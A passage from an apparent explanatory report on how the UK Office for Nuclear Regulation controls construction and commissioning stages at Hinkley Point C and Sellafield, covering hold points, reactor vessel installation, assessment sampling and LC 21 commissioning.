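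| Unit 2 reactor vessel installation | Flexible permissioning | Readiness inspection (May 2026) | Announced June 2026 |

ONR also carried out permissioning work before contractors lifted the dome onto the unit 1 reactor building, but its report on the vessel mentions this only in passing and does not name the legal power used. LI 529 seems to be the latest formal construction consent. ONR's *Approvals of (i) Nuclear Safety Committee Terms of Reference* (2026) explains that the next two instruments dealt with the Nuclear Safety Committee and with urgent safety proposals.

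The pumping station supplies filtered sea water for cooling. As with the galleries, ONR wanted to know that the structure had room for larger flows, but it chose this stage mainly for its timing. It expected a long gap between the two concrete consents and wanted a formal decision in between (ONR, 2018). It did not need a primary power for that, so it used the derived power in NNB GenCo's arrangements.

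For the bulk installation of pipes, cables, ventilation and machinery, ONR's main concern was the organisation doing the work. ONR controlled this stage through the company's own arrangements under LC 19(1), according to the listing in its *Reports related to decision to grant licence*. In its account of the assessment, the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that NNB GenCo had formed an alliance of four contractors for the job, that the site workforce would rise to 4,000, and that many of the workers would be new to the nuclear industry. The same phase had run into trouble at Flamanville in France, though not at Taishan in China. In ONR's *Permission granted for next construction phase at Hinkley Point C* (2022), its superintending inspector described the move into this phase as "a major change to the project".

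ONR let this work start although it still had doubts. It expected that supplying, training and supervising the workforce would be a major challenge, and it had seen manufacturing problems that might affect whether equipment reached the site fit for purpose. It decided against a delay because the alliance would mostly be fitting pipe supports, cable trays and ducting for the first six months or so, which gave NNB GenCo time to make improvements before the more important equipment went in. ONR used the hold point to check whether the organisation was ready to begin, but could see whether it coped at full scale only after releasing the hold point.

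Hold point 2.2.10 ended up on the wrong item after a schedule change. ONR specified it in 2018 to examine how NNB GenCo oversaw Framatome's manufacture of a large welded component. The hold point covered the first major part of the reactor's steam supply system to arrive on site, which both sides expected to be the reactor vessel. The delivery schedule then changed, and the casing of a coolant pump arrived first. ONR (2022) noted that the casing was a simple single-piece casting from an Italian factory outside Framatome, so the hold point would not fully achieve its purpose. NNB GenCo added actions to its own plan, requiring evidence that it was ready to receive equipment from Framatome's Saint-Marcel factory. ONR drew up a separate strategy for the later components and concluded that those from Framatome would need more targeted oversight. Naming the vessel in the hold point would have avoided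 the problem.

### The unit 1 reactor vessel

ONR applied a light control when the unit 1 vessel left the factory and a formal one when it was ready to go into the reactor building.

The vessel is about 13 metres long and made of low-alloy steel lined with stainless steel. NNB GenCo classes it as a high integrity component. For many other components, the designers assume a failure and show that the plant would cope. They cannot show this for the vessel, so the safety case has to show that its failure is too unlikely to need planning for. To do that, the vessel must meet requirements on materials, manufacture, inspection and analysis that go beyond the normal design code. Confidence in the vessel therefore depends heavily on the quality of the steel and on the records that prove it.

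NNB GenCo released the vessel from the Saint-Marcel factory in November 2022, and ONR permitted this by EIM&C, after its specialists had assessed the evidence on the vessel's structure. The company recorded 20 open points to settle later. ONR identified matters of its own that it expected the company to address before it would decide on installation:

- NNB GenCo still had to carry out some of the key work supporting the claim of high integrity, and ONR wanted to be confident that the work was unlikely to undermine the claim.
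- It had to close the relevant issues that ONR had raised, or make enough progress on them to leave only a low risk.
- ONR needed confidence that earlier quality shortfalls at Saint-Marcel had not affected the safety case.
- There were irregularities in the manufacturing records of Japan Steel Works for some forgings (parts shaped from hot metal under pressure) made for nuclear use. ONR had to establish whether these threatened the integrity of the vessel.

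Installation was mainly a heavy lift. Contractors would move the vessel out of its store on a self-propelled transporter, lift it to a platform 19.5 metres up, slide it through the fuel building into the reactor building, turn it upright and lower it onto a supporting ring. An accident could injure someone or damage the vessel or other structures. ONR judged that it would be unlikely to use a licence instrument for these risks alone.

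ONR decided to use a primary power because matters from the factory release were unresolved, and because the instrument would come with a published project assessment report (PAR). ONR wanted the PAR to explain publicly why it was confident in the quality of such an important component, and called this "an important factor in the decision". The board of the ONR subdivision responsible for the project endorsed the use of a primary power in March 2023, and LI 525 followed in July.

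Publication explains why ONR preferred a licence instrument to EIM&C, but not why it preferred a primary power to a derived one, since its agreement for the pumping station, under a derived power, also came with a published PAR. ONR gave a fuller answer in 2026, when it said that the formal consent reflected the complexity of the task, the vessel's importance to nuclear safety and the fact that nobody had installed one in the UK for over 30 years. The difficulty of reversing the installation probably also mattered, although ONR did not put it that way. Once welders have joined the vessel to the cooling circuit, replacing a defective one is far harder than rejecting it while it is still in storage, a problem that arose with the vessel at Flamanville 3 in France.

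When NNB GenCo applied for consent in October 2024, it had dealt with 14 of its 20 open points. ONR agreed that the other six could wait, because they did not affect the decision to install the vessel and resolving them would mostly further confirm its integrity. Of the 64 design findings, ONR had accepted 49 as closed and deferred 15. The company had also met seven relevant commitments. Most dated from before the site licence, and several concerned tests of how well the steel resists cracking.

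ONR had raised nine formal issues about the vessel's structure since 2018 and closed eight. The ninth concerned the strength of the "safe ends", short pieces that the factory welds to the vessel's nozzles so that workers on site do not have to join two different metals. During the assessment, ONR's specialists also found a minor shortfall in the evidence on the same parts. They judged that neither issue needed to delay installation.

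ONR has publicly explained little about the Japanese forgings. Its report lists the independent tests among the matters its specialists considered, but gives no results. This is a noticeable gap because ONR chose a licence instrument partly to explain its confidence in the vessel. The specialists did, however, conclude overall that the structural risks of installation were as low as reasonably practicable.

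Inspectors also checked whether the site was ready. Contractors had struggled to fit the ring on which the vessel would sit and had cut steel reinforcing bars to make room for it. ONR followed up the problem over several months and concluded that NNB GenCo had dealt with it adequately. It also reviewed the safety plans for each part of the lift and inspected the testing of the building's overhead crane.

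NNB GenCo's nuclear safety committee supported releasing the hold point in September 2024. When the company applied the next month, it still had 12 open actions of its own, which it planned to close in the four weeks before the move. ONR planned to issue the consent only about a week before the target date, so that it could see those actions being completed. It then gave consent through LI 529.

### A lighter control for the unit 2 vessel

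By the time the unit 2 vessel reached the site in January 2026, contractors had installed the first one and welded it into place (Morgan, 2026, *Second nuclear reactor delivered to Hinkley Point C power station*). The second vessel has the same safety role as the first, and its failure would be just as serious. But the task was no longer new, and ONR had watched the licensee do it once.

An ONR inspection in October 2025 had already examined how NNB GenCo controlled the release of this vessel (ONR, *Hinkley Point C*, 2026). In May 2026, ONR's inspectors carried out a single readiness inspection covering the lifting arrangements, the condition of the vessel in storage and the state of the reactor building. The inspector reported advising on four sensitive tasks in the lifting plan, and NNB GenCo acted on the advice during the visit (ONR, *Hinkley Point C*, 2026, a separate inspection summary).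 The inspector rated the arrangements green, ONR's satisfactory grade. ONR relied on the company's own hold point process, which includes its internal regulator, rather than making permission depend on the company finishing its preparations.

ONR described this as flexible permissioning, which covers both derived powers and EIM&C, and did not say which it had used. The decision was based mainly on one inspection, which suggests EIM&C, because ONR's guide links the two, particularly for repeated work.

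The quicker route makes sense for the lift, since the same contractors were repeating a method that had worked. But a sound first vessel does not prove that the forgings in the second are sound. ONR's announcement was almost entirely about installation and the time saved, with nothing comparable to the 2025 report's coverage of open points and manufacturing records. Inspectors may well have settled those questions when the vessel left the factory, but the public has less information than it had for unit 1, where ONR had treated openness as a reason for choosing the formal route.

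### Sizewell C

ONR faces the same choices at Sizewell C in Suffolk, which has the same reactor design. In its assessment of the licence application, ONR stressed that a site licence would not allow nuclear construction to begin. The licensee would need further permission under a licence condition, and that permission would depend on its pre-construction safety case. The licence took effect on 7 May 2024. ONR said in *Sizewell C* that it would use its licence powers to make the company ask permission before starting construction related to nuclear safety.

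In June 2026 ONR described Sizewell C as under construction. Preparatory work does not need consent, so the description does not show that ONR has released this hold point. ONR also said that its teams were ready to apply lessons from Hinkley Point C. Many of the tasks will be less novel the second time, which on ONR's criteria favours lighter control. But the licensee at Sizewell C is a separate company, and ONR will not automatically have the confidence in it that NNB GenCo earned with its first vessel.

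## How is a hold point released?

When ONR controls a hold point, the licensee must release it under its own procedure before ONR does. The consent for the first nuclear safety concrete at Hinkley Point C went through the full process.

### Early engagement

Inspectors and the licensee start talking well before the formal request. ONR's permissioning guide typically advises licensees to allow three months for permissioning, although the time depends on the scope and quality of the submission.

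Early meetings let inspectors influence a proposal while it is still easy to change. ONR wants inspectors to give advice if they suspect that the licensee will close off options, depart from established good practice, try something novel or settle on a design without comparing the alternatives properly. On a large project, specialists may also visit the site, a factory or a test facility so that they know what to sample later.

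ONR limits this contact because of the risk to its independence and because too many meetings distract the licensee. Inspectors should agree in advance on the purpose of each meeting and avoid routinely attending in large numbers.

### The licensee's own release

At Hinkley Point C, NNB GenCo starts its internal release of a hold point by listing the actions it must complete first, and its staff collect evidence that the actions are complete. The company's internal regulator, an assurance team independent of the project, separately assesses readiness. The nuclear safety committee advises, and a hold point panel decides whether to agree to the release. For a primary hold point, the board must also endorse the panel's decision.

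If some actions are still open when the panel meets, the company records them in a residual action plan with a target date for each. The panel can then agree to the release on condition that staff complete the plan.

Before formal assessment begins, ONR's lead inspector checks that the licensee has responded to any advice it received during this process.

### Choosing what to examine

ONR seldom assesses a whole submission. *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment* (Dallas, 2022) tells specialist inspectors to review the main claims broadly, then spend most of their effort on matters that are significant, novel or uncertain. They may also sample some less significant areas.

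The recommended method is a "deep thin slice", in which the inspector follows one narrow subject through every layer of the documents. For example, an inspector might take the claim that a cooling pipe would survive an earthquake and trace it from the summary to the stress calculation, then to the ground measurements behind that. An inspector who finds a weakness should check more samples for the same fault. When time is short, the inspector should take fewer samples but examine each in the same depth. Three or four samples are enough for most inspections, and the inspector normally picks them so that the licensee cannot offer only its best work.

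Before reading much of the submission, inspectors should work out for themselves what it ought to contain. The most serious fault is often something the licensee has left out, and a reader who follows the document is unlikely to notice it.

Inspectors then check how well the licensee's claims, arguments and evidence fit together. They should be suspicious of a submission that has a lot of data but little argument, or long arguments but little data. They can reject a poor submission if they explain its specific faults, but should remember that the licensee writes its safety case for its own staff, not for the regulator.

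Dallas also deals with three practical problems:

- **Oral assurances.** If a point is central to the case, the inspector must get supporting evidence. On lesser points, an inspector may accept someone's word, for instance if the matter is factual and the speaker is competent to vouch for it. The record should name that person.
- **Gaps between specialists.** Two inspectors may each assume that the other is covering a subject on the boundary between their fields, so they should agree at the start who will do it.
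- **Differences between the documents and the plant.** Contractors may have built something other than what the safety case describes, so inspectors should test claims on site where they can.

For the last of these, the lead inspector can order a readiness inspection to check whether the licensee is following the arrangements it has described.

Each specialist rates the formal submission green, amber or red. Green normally leads to a recommendation to give permission. For amber the inspector considers withholding permission, and for red the inspector withholds it. The rating applies to the submission as the licensee sent it, so improvements that ONR prompts during the assessment do not raise the rating. ONR can then see when the licensee's internal review let a weak case through, even if the final version is good.

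### The report, the signature and publication

The lead inspector brings the specialists' advice together in the PAR, taking account of the views of the nuclear safety committee, the internal regulator and other regulators, such as the Environment Agency. A superintending inspector, the senior grade that normally accepts PARs, decides whether the reasoning supports the recommendation.

The independent inspector checks the licence instrument for clerical errors, such as wrong licence numbers or document references. The inspector also checks that it satisfies the licence condition and that its technical and legal content is sound.

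The authority to sign a release comes from the chief nuclear inspector. The Energy Act 2013 gives regulatory decisions to the chief nuclear inspector, who makes them independently of ONR's board and can delegate them to qualified staff (Howard, 2024, *Scheme of delegation*). Anyone who delegates a power remains accountable for its use.

Under ONR's May 2025 scheme, the senior director of regulation can grant consents and issue directions, and can pass those powers to a director of regulation. Superintending inspectors can issue specifications and agreements. A superintending inspector can therefore impose a hold point under LC 19(4) but cannot release it, except in a nuclear emergency. The job titles may have changed since then, as ONR's *Deputy Chief Nuclear Inspector candidate brief* (2026) advertised a deputy who would manage the directors of regulation.

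ONR sends its decision to the licensee and publishes the PAR after removing any sensitive details. The published report on the first concrete gives the job titles of the officials who wrote, reviewed and accepted it, but not their names.

### Contentious decisions

In exceptional cases, ONR can add an enhanced decision-making process. The permissioning guide reserves it for decisions that might raise risk temporarily to reduce it in the long term, that depend heavily on wider strategic factors, or that are likely to attract outside scrutiny or a serious challenge from the licensee. Either the official who will accept the PAR or the division's director can invoke the process.

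After completing the normal review, the official emails the unsigned report to consultees, who typically include another superintending inspector and an independent inspector agreed with the director. The email explains why ONR is using the process and why it chose these people. The consultees normally have five working days to say in writing whether they support the decision, and why.

The consultees may not discuss the case or share their answers until all of them have replied. ONR says this is to avoid "group-think". If the consultees conferred first, a confident or senior colleague could sway the others, and ONR might mistake the resulting agreement for several independent judgements.

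The decision can go ahead only if every consultee supports it. If one objects, ONR must resolve the disagreement and record how it did so, and the director can call a panel to hear from the specialists involved. The official then signs the report, or rejects it and commissions more work.

The consultees answer separately, which keeps them from influencing one another, but they can all be swayed by the same report, written by colleagues who recommend the decision. Under the guide, they need only give their view of that decision, without reviewing the evidence afresh. They are well placed to spot a weak argument but less likely to notice that a specialist has missed a fault in the plant.

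### What ONR found wanting in 2014

ONR held its first convergence point, a review at Hinkley Point C, in December 2014. The findings give a baseline for judging the 2017 consent. ONR found that NNB GenCo's arrangements for complying with the licence conditions were good practice for that stage, and it was satisfied with progress on security. Its main concerns were the design and the organisation.

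NNB GenCo wanted to start building before its new safety report was ready. The existing report dated from 2012, and the company would not formally submit the replacement until after work on the technical galleries had begun. ONR therefore told NNB GenCo to do four things:

- show that unfinished parts of the design would not affect the first structures
- make enough progress on the important findings from the generic design assessment
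- deliver detailed design documents early enough for ONR to assess them
- supervise the reactor's designer closely enough to be sure of an adequate safety case

ONR judged that the organisation was approaching the standard it would expect for a first consent, but that some areas needed more attention or staff. It listed ten subjects to follow, including the internal regulator, safety culture, quality assurance, records and the testing of supply chain procedures. It also wanted the company to update its "nuclear baseline", the staffing that nuclear safety requires, to match the demands of construction.

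### What changed before the consent

To deal with the missing safety report, NNB GenCo wrote a separate safety justification for the galleries to supplement the 2012 report. ONR's specialists assessed an early version. Most found that it supported consent, but the specialists in external hazards (such as earthquakes and flooding), civil engineering, and radioactive waste and decommissioning did not.

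ONR raised formal issues at level 3 on a scale where level 1 is the most serious. NNB GenCo supplied more justification, and the specialists accepted it. An inspector cannot close a level 3 issue alone, so the ONR board that oversaw new reactor construction also had to agree, which it did.

NNB GenCo also worked through the 716 design findings ONR had made in the generic design assessment. ONR wanted 42 of them resolved by the time the first concrete was poured, and the company chose to close or make progress on another 82 by then. ONR accepted that every required finding was either closed or covered by an interim form showing adequate progress. By the end of 2016, ONR had also received all but 5 of the 127 documents in an advanced draft of the new safety report.

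NNB GenCo had also set up a quality branch under an experienced head and opened command centres in Paris, in Bristol and on the site, where its staff worked alongside those of the designer and the suppliers. Contractors had practised on mock-ups of a reactor auxiliary building and of the galleries. ONR considered that the internal regulator now had enough people with the right expertise.

Audits had found weaknesses in suppliers' safety culture, and ONR was still unhappy with how NNB GenCo managed AREVA, the French group whose reactor business later became Framatome. ONR allowed the galleries to go ahead because they did not depend on AREVA's work. The 2014 review had also suggested raising a formal issue about the safety case for a turbine breaking apart, but the 2017 report does not say what became of it.

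### From specification to consent

ONR specified the first concrete as a hold point shortly after the government gave the project its final go-ahead. It took legal advice on the hold point's wording and later used the same wording in the consent, so that the consent covered exactly the work that had been on hold.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2016 | ONR issues specification LI 504 |
| 2 November 2016 | The nuclear safety committee considers the evidence |
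| 4 November 2016 | The hold point panel agrees to the release, subject to a residual action plan |
| 30 November 2016 | NNB GenCo's board approves the release |
| 6 December 2016 | The company responds to ONR's issues on the galleries |
| 16 December 2016 | The company formally requests consent |
| 20 February 2017 | The company tells ONR and the Environment Agency that it has completed the plan |
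| 23 February 2017 | The Environment Agency raises no objection |
| 2 March 2017 | ONR accepts the PAR |
| March 2017 | ONR grants consent through LI 509 |

NNB GenCo had set itself 92 actions for its internal release. They ranged from staffing and contracts to the safety case and site readiness. The internal regulator added nine more.

The company sent its request with a summary, the document supporting its internal release, the residual action plan and the internal regulator's assessment. It also referred ONR to the 2012 safety report, the justification for the galleries, its response to ONR's issues and the minutes of the nuclear safety committee. ONR added evidence from its own site inspections and from meetings with the company and its main contractors.

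ONR divided its assessment into five areas, and each produced a recommendation or a statement that nothing stood in the way of consent.

**Design and safety case.** Specialists examined the strength of the galleries as well as the options that building them would foreclose.

ONR assessed organisational capability across 17 workstreams and seven assessment reports. These covered, among other things, project management, procurement, record keeping, learning from experience, the internal regulator, staff training and the "intelligent customer" role, which is the ability to specify and judge work bought from others. Over two years, inspectors held regular meetings, watched key meetings and training events, and interviewed directors.

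Inspectors checking licence compliance concentrated on the conditions that mattered at this stage, such as those on construction, design changes, training and incidents. NNB GenCo had already used its hold point procedure to release the start of deep excavation, so ONR could see how it worked in practice.

**Conventional health, safety and fire.** ONR had too few construction safety specialists for a project of this size, so it authorised experienced HSE inspectors to act on its behalf.

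**Security and safeguards.** ONR approved the latest site security plan in September 2016. ONR and Euratom, which ran the safeguards inspections at the time, were satisfied with the company's cooperation.

ONR also checked some legal matters largely unrelated to the concrete work. NNB GenCo needed secure rights over the site for the life of the plant, and it had signed a long lease after the government's go-ahead. The Energy Act 2008 required an approved programme to fund decommissioning before construction began. The government was responsible for enforcing that requirement, but ONR would have hesitated to consent to work that might break the law.

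NNB GenCo's hold point panel chair and head of assurance signed off the last item, the residual action plan, after the internal regulator had reviewed the process and audited the evidence. ONR commended this as good practice. The head of new reactor construction then accepted the project assessment report, which recommended that another official, the head of the new reactors programme, sign the consent.

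ONR accepted the PAR 11 weeks after the formal request, within the three months it now advises. But it had been assessing the justification for the galleries before the request, and the organisation for much longer. Without that earlier assessment, a licensee would probably wait more than three months.

### What a sample can miss

Sampling is much better at catching faults repeated throughout a submission than isolated ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a safety case contains 100 calculations and an inspector picks four at random. If 50 of the 100 use the same mistaken method, the inspector has about a 94% chance of seeing it. If only five contain an error, the chance of finding any of them is about 19%.

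Real inspectors should do better than that, because they choose the significant and uncertain items where an error would matter most. Dallas also considers a weakness found by sampling "most unlikely to be an isolated case". This is a sensible way to treat the faults that sampling finds, but it gives no assurance about a single bad weld or wrong input that nobody sampled.

ONR therefore relies on the internal regulator to see that the licensee has checked the rest. In 2017, ONR took confidence from the internal regulator's findings because they were generally similar to its own. Such agreement is reassuring if the two reviewers work separately, but they would also agree if both had missed the same problem.

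ONR's sampling was thin in places. ONR had not yet completed its first assessment of a summary statement on design changes under LC 20, but it judged the company's arrangements adequate based on what inspectors had seen in regular meetings. This was a modest risk for the galleries, though it would have been harder to defend at a stage that fixed more of the design.

### Releasing a hold point with actions still open

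NNB GenCo's board approved the release while a short list of actions in the residual plan was still open, but ONR waited until the company had closed them all. A board that approves early can lose control of the remaining actions, and the internal regulator's audit helped protect against that.

ONR did grant consent with other matters unresolved. It had concerns about the safety case for later stages, wanted the company to improve its safety documentation arrangements, and accepted interim forms for some design findings. It treated the open points on the first reactor vessel the same way.

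This is reasonable if the unfinished work cannot change what the next stage makes permanent and ONR will have another chance to stop the project. Both were true in 2017. The galleries did not depend on the matters ONR deferred, and ONR had already specified the nuclear island concrete as a hold point. ONR also returned to its concern about AREVA when it placed a hold point on the first major component delivery in 2018.

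The weakest step is deciding that an open matter belongs to a later stage. The licensee usually wants to start work, and ONR does not want to delay it without good cause, so both have a reason to defer a doubtful item. If they are wrong, they may find out only after the concrete has set. As a safeguard, ONR has to give its reasons in a PAR that others can read.

### Early contact and independence

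The first-concrete assessment also shows what early contact can achieve. ONR examined the galleries in two stages to find problems early and reduce the risk of a late consent. The three dissatisfied specialist groups raised their issues before NNB GenCo made its formal request. If ONR had waited, the company would have learned of them when contractors were ready to pour.

The drawback is that inspectors who have spent months explaining what is wrong with a case may find it hard to reject the corrected version, because they have in a sense helped to write it. Dallas tries to limit this by having inspectors explain what the law requires while leaving the licensee to choose and take responsibility for the solution. Inspectors must also tell their managers if they think they have lost their objectivity, although people do not always notice this in themselves.

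The separation of roles is probably a stronger safeguard. The inspectors who attend the meetings do not sign the consent, and officials who were less involved have to find the PAR persuasive. All of them work for ONR, but the Environment Agency was asked to comment on the report, and a court or public inquiry could examine the decision later.

ONR also uses regulatory sandboxes, discussions in which companies can test new ideas with regulators outside any formal permissioning process. It ran one with the Environment Agency in 2023 on two possible uses of AI in the nuclear sector (ONR, 2025). Keeping these discussions separate from a live request makes it easier for inspectors to speak freely without seeming to promise a consent.

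Time pressure also threatens independence. A government letter quoted in World Nuclear News' *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations* asked for a rigorous review of internal processes to find where delay could be reduced. Under Dallas's guidance, a licensee's deadline may affect how soon inspectors start on a case, but not how much assessment they consider necessary. If a submission arrives late and the date for the next stage does not move, ONR must either delay the work or examine fewer samples and so be more likely to miss an isolated error.

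## What must be shown before a new plant is commissioned and operated?

While a plant is under construction, ONR judges it mainly from calculations, manufacturing records and inspections. Commissioning adds measurements from working equipment, which can contradict the safety case. LC 21 governs how the licensee collects this evidence and what it must do with it before operating the plant.

### What LC 21 requires

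LC 21(4) repeats the staging rule of LC 19(4) almost word for word, so ONR may specify that a stage of commissioning needs its consent. LC 21 also has requirements that LC 19 lacks.

Under LC 21(5), the licensee must appoint one or more suitably qualified people to control, witness, record and assess the tests. Inspectors check how independent these people are and whether they can challenge a result, according to ONR's inspection guide *LC21* (reissued April 2026). Independence matters because a contractor that has just installed a pump has an interest in seeing it pass.

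Licence Condition 21(6) requires full and accurate records of every test, including failures. If a valve sticks twice and opens on the third attempt, all three results belong in the record, because recording only the pass would make an unreliable valve look sound.

LC 21(7) bars the licensee from operating the plant until it has completed the appropriate stage of commissioning and considered a report of the results. The licensee must also have considered a safety case that covers every modification since construction began, any changes that came out of commissioning, and their effect on operation. The bar applies without ONR having to specify it.

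The condition requires the licensee to have "considered" these documents, but doesn't set a standard they must meet. The protection therefore depends on the quality of the licensee's review, which LC 21(1) requires to be adequate. For this reason, ONR expects inspectors to check that the right body has reviewed each stage report, and that the licensee has brought the results into the safety case before starting the next stage.

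The bar has one exception, for operation "for the purpose of commissioning". Without it, nobody could test a reactor at power. A reactor can therefore supply electricity to the grid during power tests while still legally in commissioning.

Under LC 21(8), ONR can notify the licensee that it must submit this safety case and obtain consent to operate. Without this notification, the licensee can start normal operation once it has finished its own review. ONR can use LC 21(4) to control the intermediate stages, LC 21(8) to control the final one, or both.

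### From inactive to active commissioning

ONR expects the tests to challenge the plant progressively, and its guide gives inactive, trace-active and active commissioning as an example of the sequence.

In inactive commissioning, engineers run the plant without radioactive material, often with water or a harmless substitute. They check that equipment, controls and alarms work, and test the operating procedures. Staff can still replace faulty components by hand. At this stage the licensee should identify the safety features that it cannot demonstrate without radioactivity.

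Trace-active commissioning introduces a small amount of radioactive material. Engineers can then see whether radiation detectors respond, whether shielding has gaps and whether contamination stays inside the pipework. If something leaks, the dose and the clean-up are small.

In active commissioning, the plant handles its real material in working quantities. Engineers can fully check heat output, radiation levels and chemical behaviour only at this stage. Repairs also become harder, because workers may need shielding or remote tools to reach equipment they could have touched a few weeks earlier.

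Before radioactive material arrives, the licensee must rehearse its emergency arrangements and define when its operating rules, safety systems and maintenance regime take effect. It should also have settled its technical queries and kept count of its concessions, which are decisions to accept departures from the specification. A single concession may be harmless, but a system with 30 of them may have lost much of its safety margin, so ONR expects licensees to manage them together.

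### The sequence for a pressurised water reactor

A pressurised water reactor, the type at Hinkley Point C, has no separate trace-active stage like a chemical plant's, but it reaches a similar intermediate condition when the core first becomes critical at almost no power.

In the cold hydrostatic test, engineers pressurise the cooling circuit with water because water barely compresses and so stores little energy. A weak weld is therefore more likely to leak than to burst violently, as it might with gas.

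The hot functional test heats the circuit to roughly 300°C at about 155 times atmospheric pressure. Pipes lengthen as they heat, so engineers check that the supports let them move. They also measure vibration. If a test goes badly, they can stop the heating by switching off the coolant pumps. This is the last full test before the fuel's own heat, which continues after shutdown, becomes a hazard.

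Operators then load the fuel. Control rods and boron dissolved in the water absorb neutrons and prevent a chain reaction. Once the vessel is closed, engineers can measure how quickly the rods fall into the core.

To reach first criticality, operators withdraw rods and dilute the boron in small steps while they count neutrons. Let *k* be the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. While *k* is below 1, a steady neutron source in the core produces a neutron population proportional to 1/(1 − *k*), which is 10 at *k* = 0.90, 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. The reciprocal of the count rate therefore falls towards zero as the reactor approaches criticality, and engineers can plot it to estimate when the reactor will become critical.

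Engineers compare the boron concentration at criticality with the value the designers predicted. A large difference would mean the model of the core is wrong, and the accident calculations use the same kind of model. The engineers also check that the chain reaction weakens as the water warms. This effect normally helps keep the power stable, but too much boron can cancel it.

During power raising, engineers measure how heat is distributed across the core at each power level. They deliberately trip equipment, for example by disconnecting the generator, to see whether the plant settles safely. Some claims take a long period of steady running to confirm, and ONR expects the licensee to identify these in advance.

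### When a test contradicts the safety case

Suppose, with invented figures, that the safety case assumes the control rods will be fully inserted three seconds after a shutdown signal, and the test gives 3.4 seconds. The accident calculations that rely on the three-second figure no longer hold for the plant as built. The licensee could repair the mechanism and test again, repeat the calculations with the slower time and show that the fuel still stays within its limits, or restrict the reactor's power. Under ONR's guide, it should resolve the discrepancy before the next stage. Repeating the test until one attempt takes less than three seconds would not resolve it, because the slow result would remain unexplained.

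Passing a test gives weaker information than failing it, because a pass confirms the claim only for the conditions tested. Engineers cannot test some claims directly at all. For example, they do not break a main cooling pipe on a new reactor to see how the emergency systems respond. Reliability claims are also hard to confirm by testing, since engineers would need about 30,000 consecutive successes to be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. The case for such a system has to combine limited testing with analysis, design standards and experience elsewhere.

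A test can refute a claim only if the licensee knows that the test bears on it. In May 2024, ONR inspected how Hinkley Point C's safety requirements were carried through to its commissioning procedures and found significant shortfalls. Inspectors could not clearly trace requirements to tests, and the licensee, NNB GenCo, had departed from the process described in its own safety case. ONR raised a level 3 issue with four actions.

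ONR returned in November 2025 and examined the electronic cabinets that control the turbine side of the plant and its electrical distribution. These were the first control cabinets installed and commissioned on the site, and NNB GenCo needed them to energise a transformer. By then the company had reinstated a document that links safety criteria to commissioning activities and added a matrix that links each control function to its tests. The matrix also records what the factory has tested, which helps identify what engineers still have to test on site. The inspector closed the issue and gave five pieces of advice.

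ONR found this gap while the work was still at the electrical stage, about 18 months before it was satisfied with the remedy. If the gap had persisted until hot testing, NNB GenCo might have had many successful results but been unable to show that they covered every safety requirement. However, the November inspection sampled only one set of cabinets. NNB GenCo plans to use the matrix alone for the main control systems that Framatome supplies, so the evidence from that sample only partly applies to them.

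### Credit for tests on an earlier plant

Some tests, called first-plant-only tests, are so demanding that developers run them only on the first reactor of a design. Engineers may fit temporary sensors inside the vessel to measure how the flow of water shakes its internal parts. ONR lets a licensee use the results to describe how a system or component performs, if the licensee justifies doing so. Inspectors check the justification against a common position that regulators from several countries published in April 2018 through the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme.

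The argument for crediting later plants with a test done on the first is that the test examines the design they share, so repeating it at every plant would add cost and delay and might reveal little. But two plants of the same nominal design may differ in ways that affect the result. A licensee would need to show that the relevant dimensions, materials, flow rates and temperatures match, that the first plant's measurements were sound, and that no later modification has changed the behaviour tested.

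Each new plant needs tests of its own workmanship, because results from an earlier reactor cannot show that a contractor at another site has wired a pump correctly or made a sound weld. Hinkley Point C could in principle benefit from results at earlier reactors of its design, the EPR, but the design changes that NNB GenCo has made for the UK would have to be considered first.

ONR allows a licensee to claim credit for inactive tests at a manufacturer's works, where appropriate. A licensee that commissions a plant in modules must still show that the whole system works once the modules are connected.

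### A Sellafield silo goes active

Sellafield, in Cumbria, is the UK's main site for storing and treating old nuclear waste. Its Pile Fuel Cladding Silo holds metal casing stripped from used reactor fuel. It was full by 1972, according to Sellafield Ltd (2026), and the site's operators then kept it under care and maintenance. To empty the silo, Sellafield Ltd, the licensee, installed retrieval equipment on one of its compartments.

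Sellafield Ltd asked ONR to agree to the start of active commissioning. In September 2021 ONR carried out a readiness inspection of how the company was putting the retrieval safety case into practice. ONR's *Licence Condition 22* (2021) described retrieving the waste as a major step towards reducing the hazard, but also a "step change" from merely watching over it, because opening an old silo adds temporary risks.

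ONR's *Agreement to commence active commissioning of the Pile Fuel Cladding Silos*, a project assessment report of 25 February 2022, covers the agreement to active commissioning and the move into the first phase of retrievals. ONR used a derived power in the licensee's LC 22 arrangements because the new equipment modified an existing plant. LC 21's duties also apply to commissioning on existing plant, so the tests still needed stages, qualified people and records.

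Retrievals began in August 2023, about 18 months after ONR's report. In 2024/25, Sellafield Ltd met its target of retrieving enough waste to fill 18 storage boxes, and it is now trying to increase the pace safely. The slow start resembles raising a reactor's power in steps, since the licensee first handles small quantities and learns how the equipment behaves with real waste.

Evaporator D, a new £750 million plant at the same site, had a longer proving period. It boils down highly radioactive liquid so that another plant can turn the residue into glass. Operators started it on 8 December 2017 and began 12 months of demonstrating its capability to regulators, according to *D-day as evaporator starts its mission* (2017), published by SONE, a group that supports nuclear energy. In January 2018 ONR said it had assessed and inspected the project before start-up (Dalton, 2018, *UK Regulator Announces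 'Significant Recent Progress' At Sellafield*). The evaporator was therefore treating real waste while its owner was still proving that it worked, which the exception in LC 21(7) permits.

ONR still controls stages of this kind at Sellafield. In April 2026 it inspected the commissioning arrangements for the Box Encapsulation Plant, where the next hold point covers inactive commissioning. ONR's *Sellafield* (2026) records that the inspection will be used as evidence in a permissioning decision record, the short form of reasons used for EIM&C. So ONR can place a light hold point on tests that involve no radioactivity.

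### Hinkley Point C in late 2026

Early commissioning at Hinkley Point C has begun while construction continues. World Nuclear News reported on 1 October 2026, in *Hinkley Point C completes 620-metre tunnel for fish*, that a boring machine had just finished a tunnel under the Bristol Channel. Work under LC 19, LC 20 and LC 21 therefore overlaps. ONR expects the commissioning strategy for such a project to explain how each system passes from installers to testers, because the two groups could otherwise disagree about whether a cable is live.

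BusinessGreen's *Hinkley Point C* reports that EDF now expects the first reactor to start generating in 2030, a year later than its previous estimate, at a further cost of €2.5 billion. It also gives 2030 as the start of commissioning, but this can only refer to the later stages, because ONR was already inspecting commissioning work on the site.

ONR has published several findings about the company's preparations:

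- In an inspection summary published in December 2025, ONR reported good progress on the operating rules and instructions that the plant will need by active commissioning. Inspectors found minor problems with the maintenance of the reactor building's crane.
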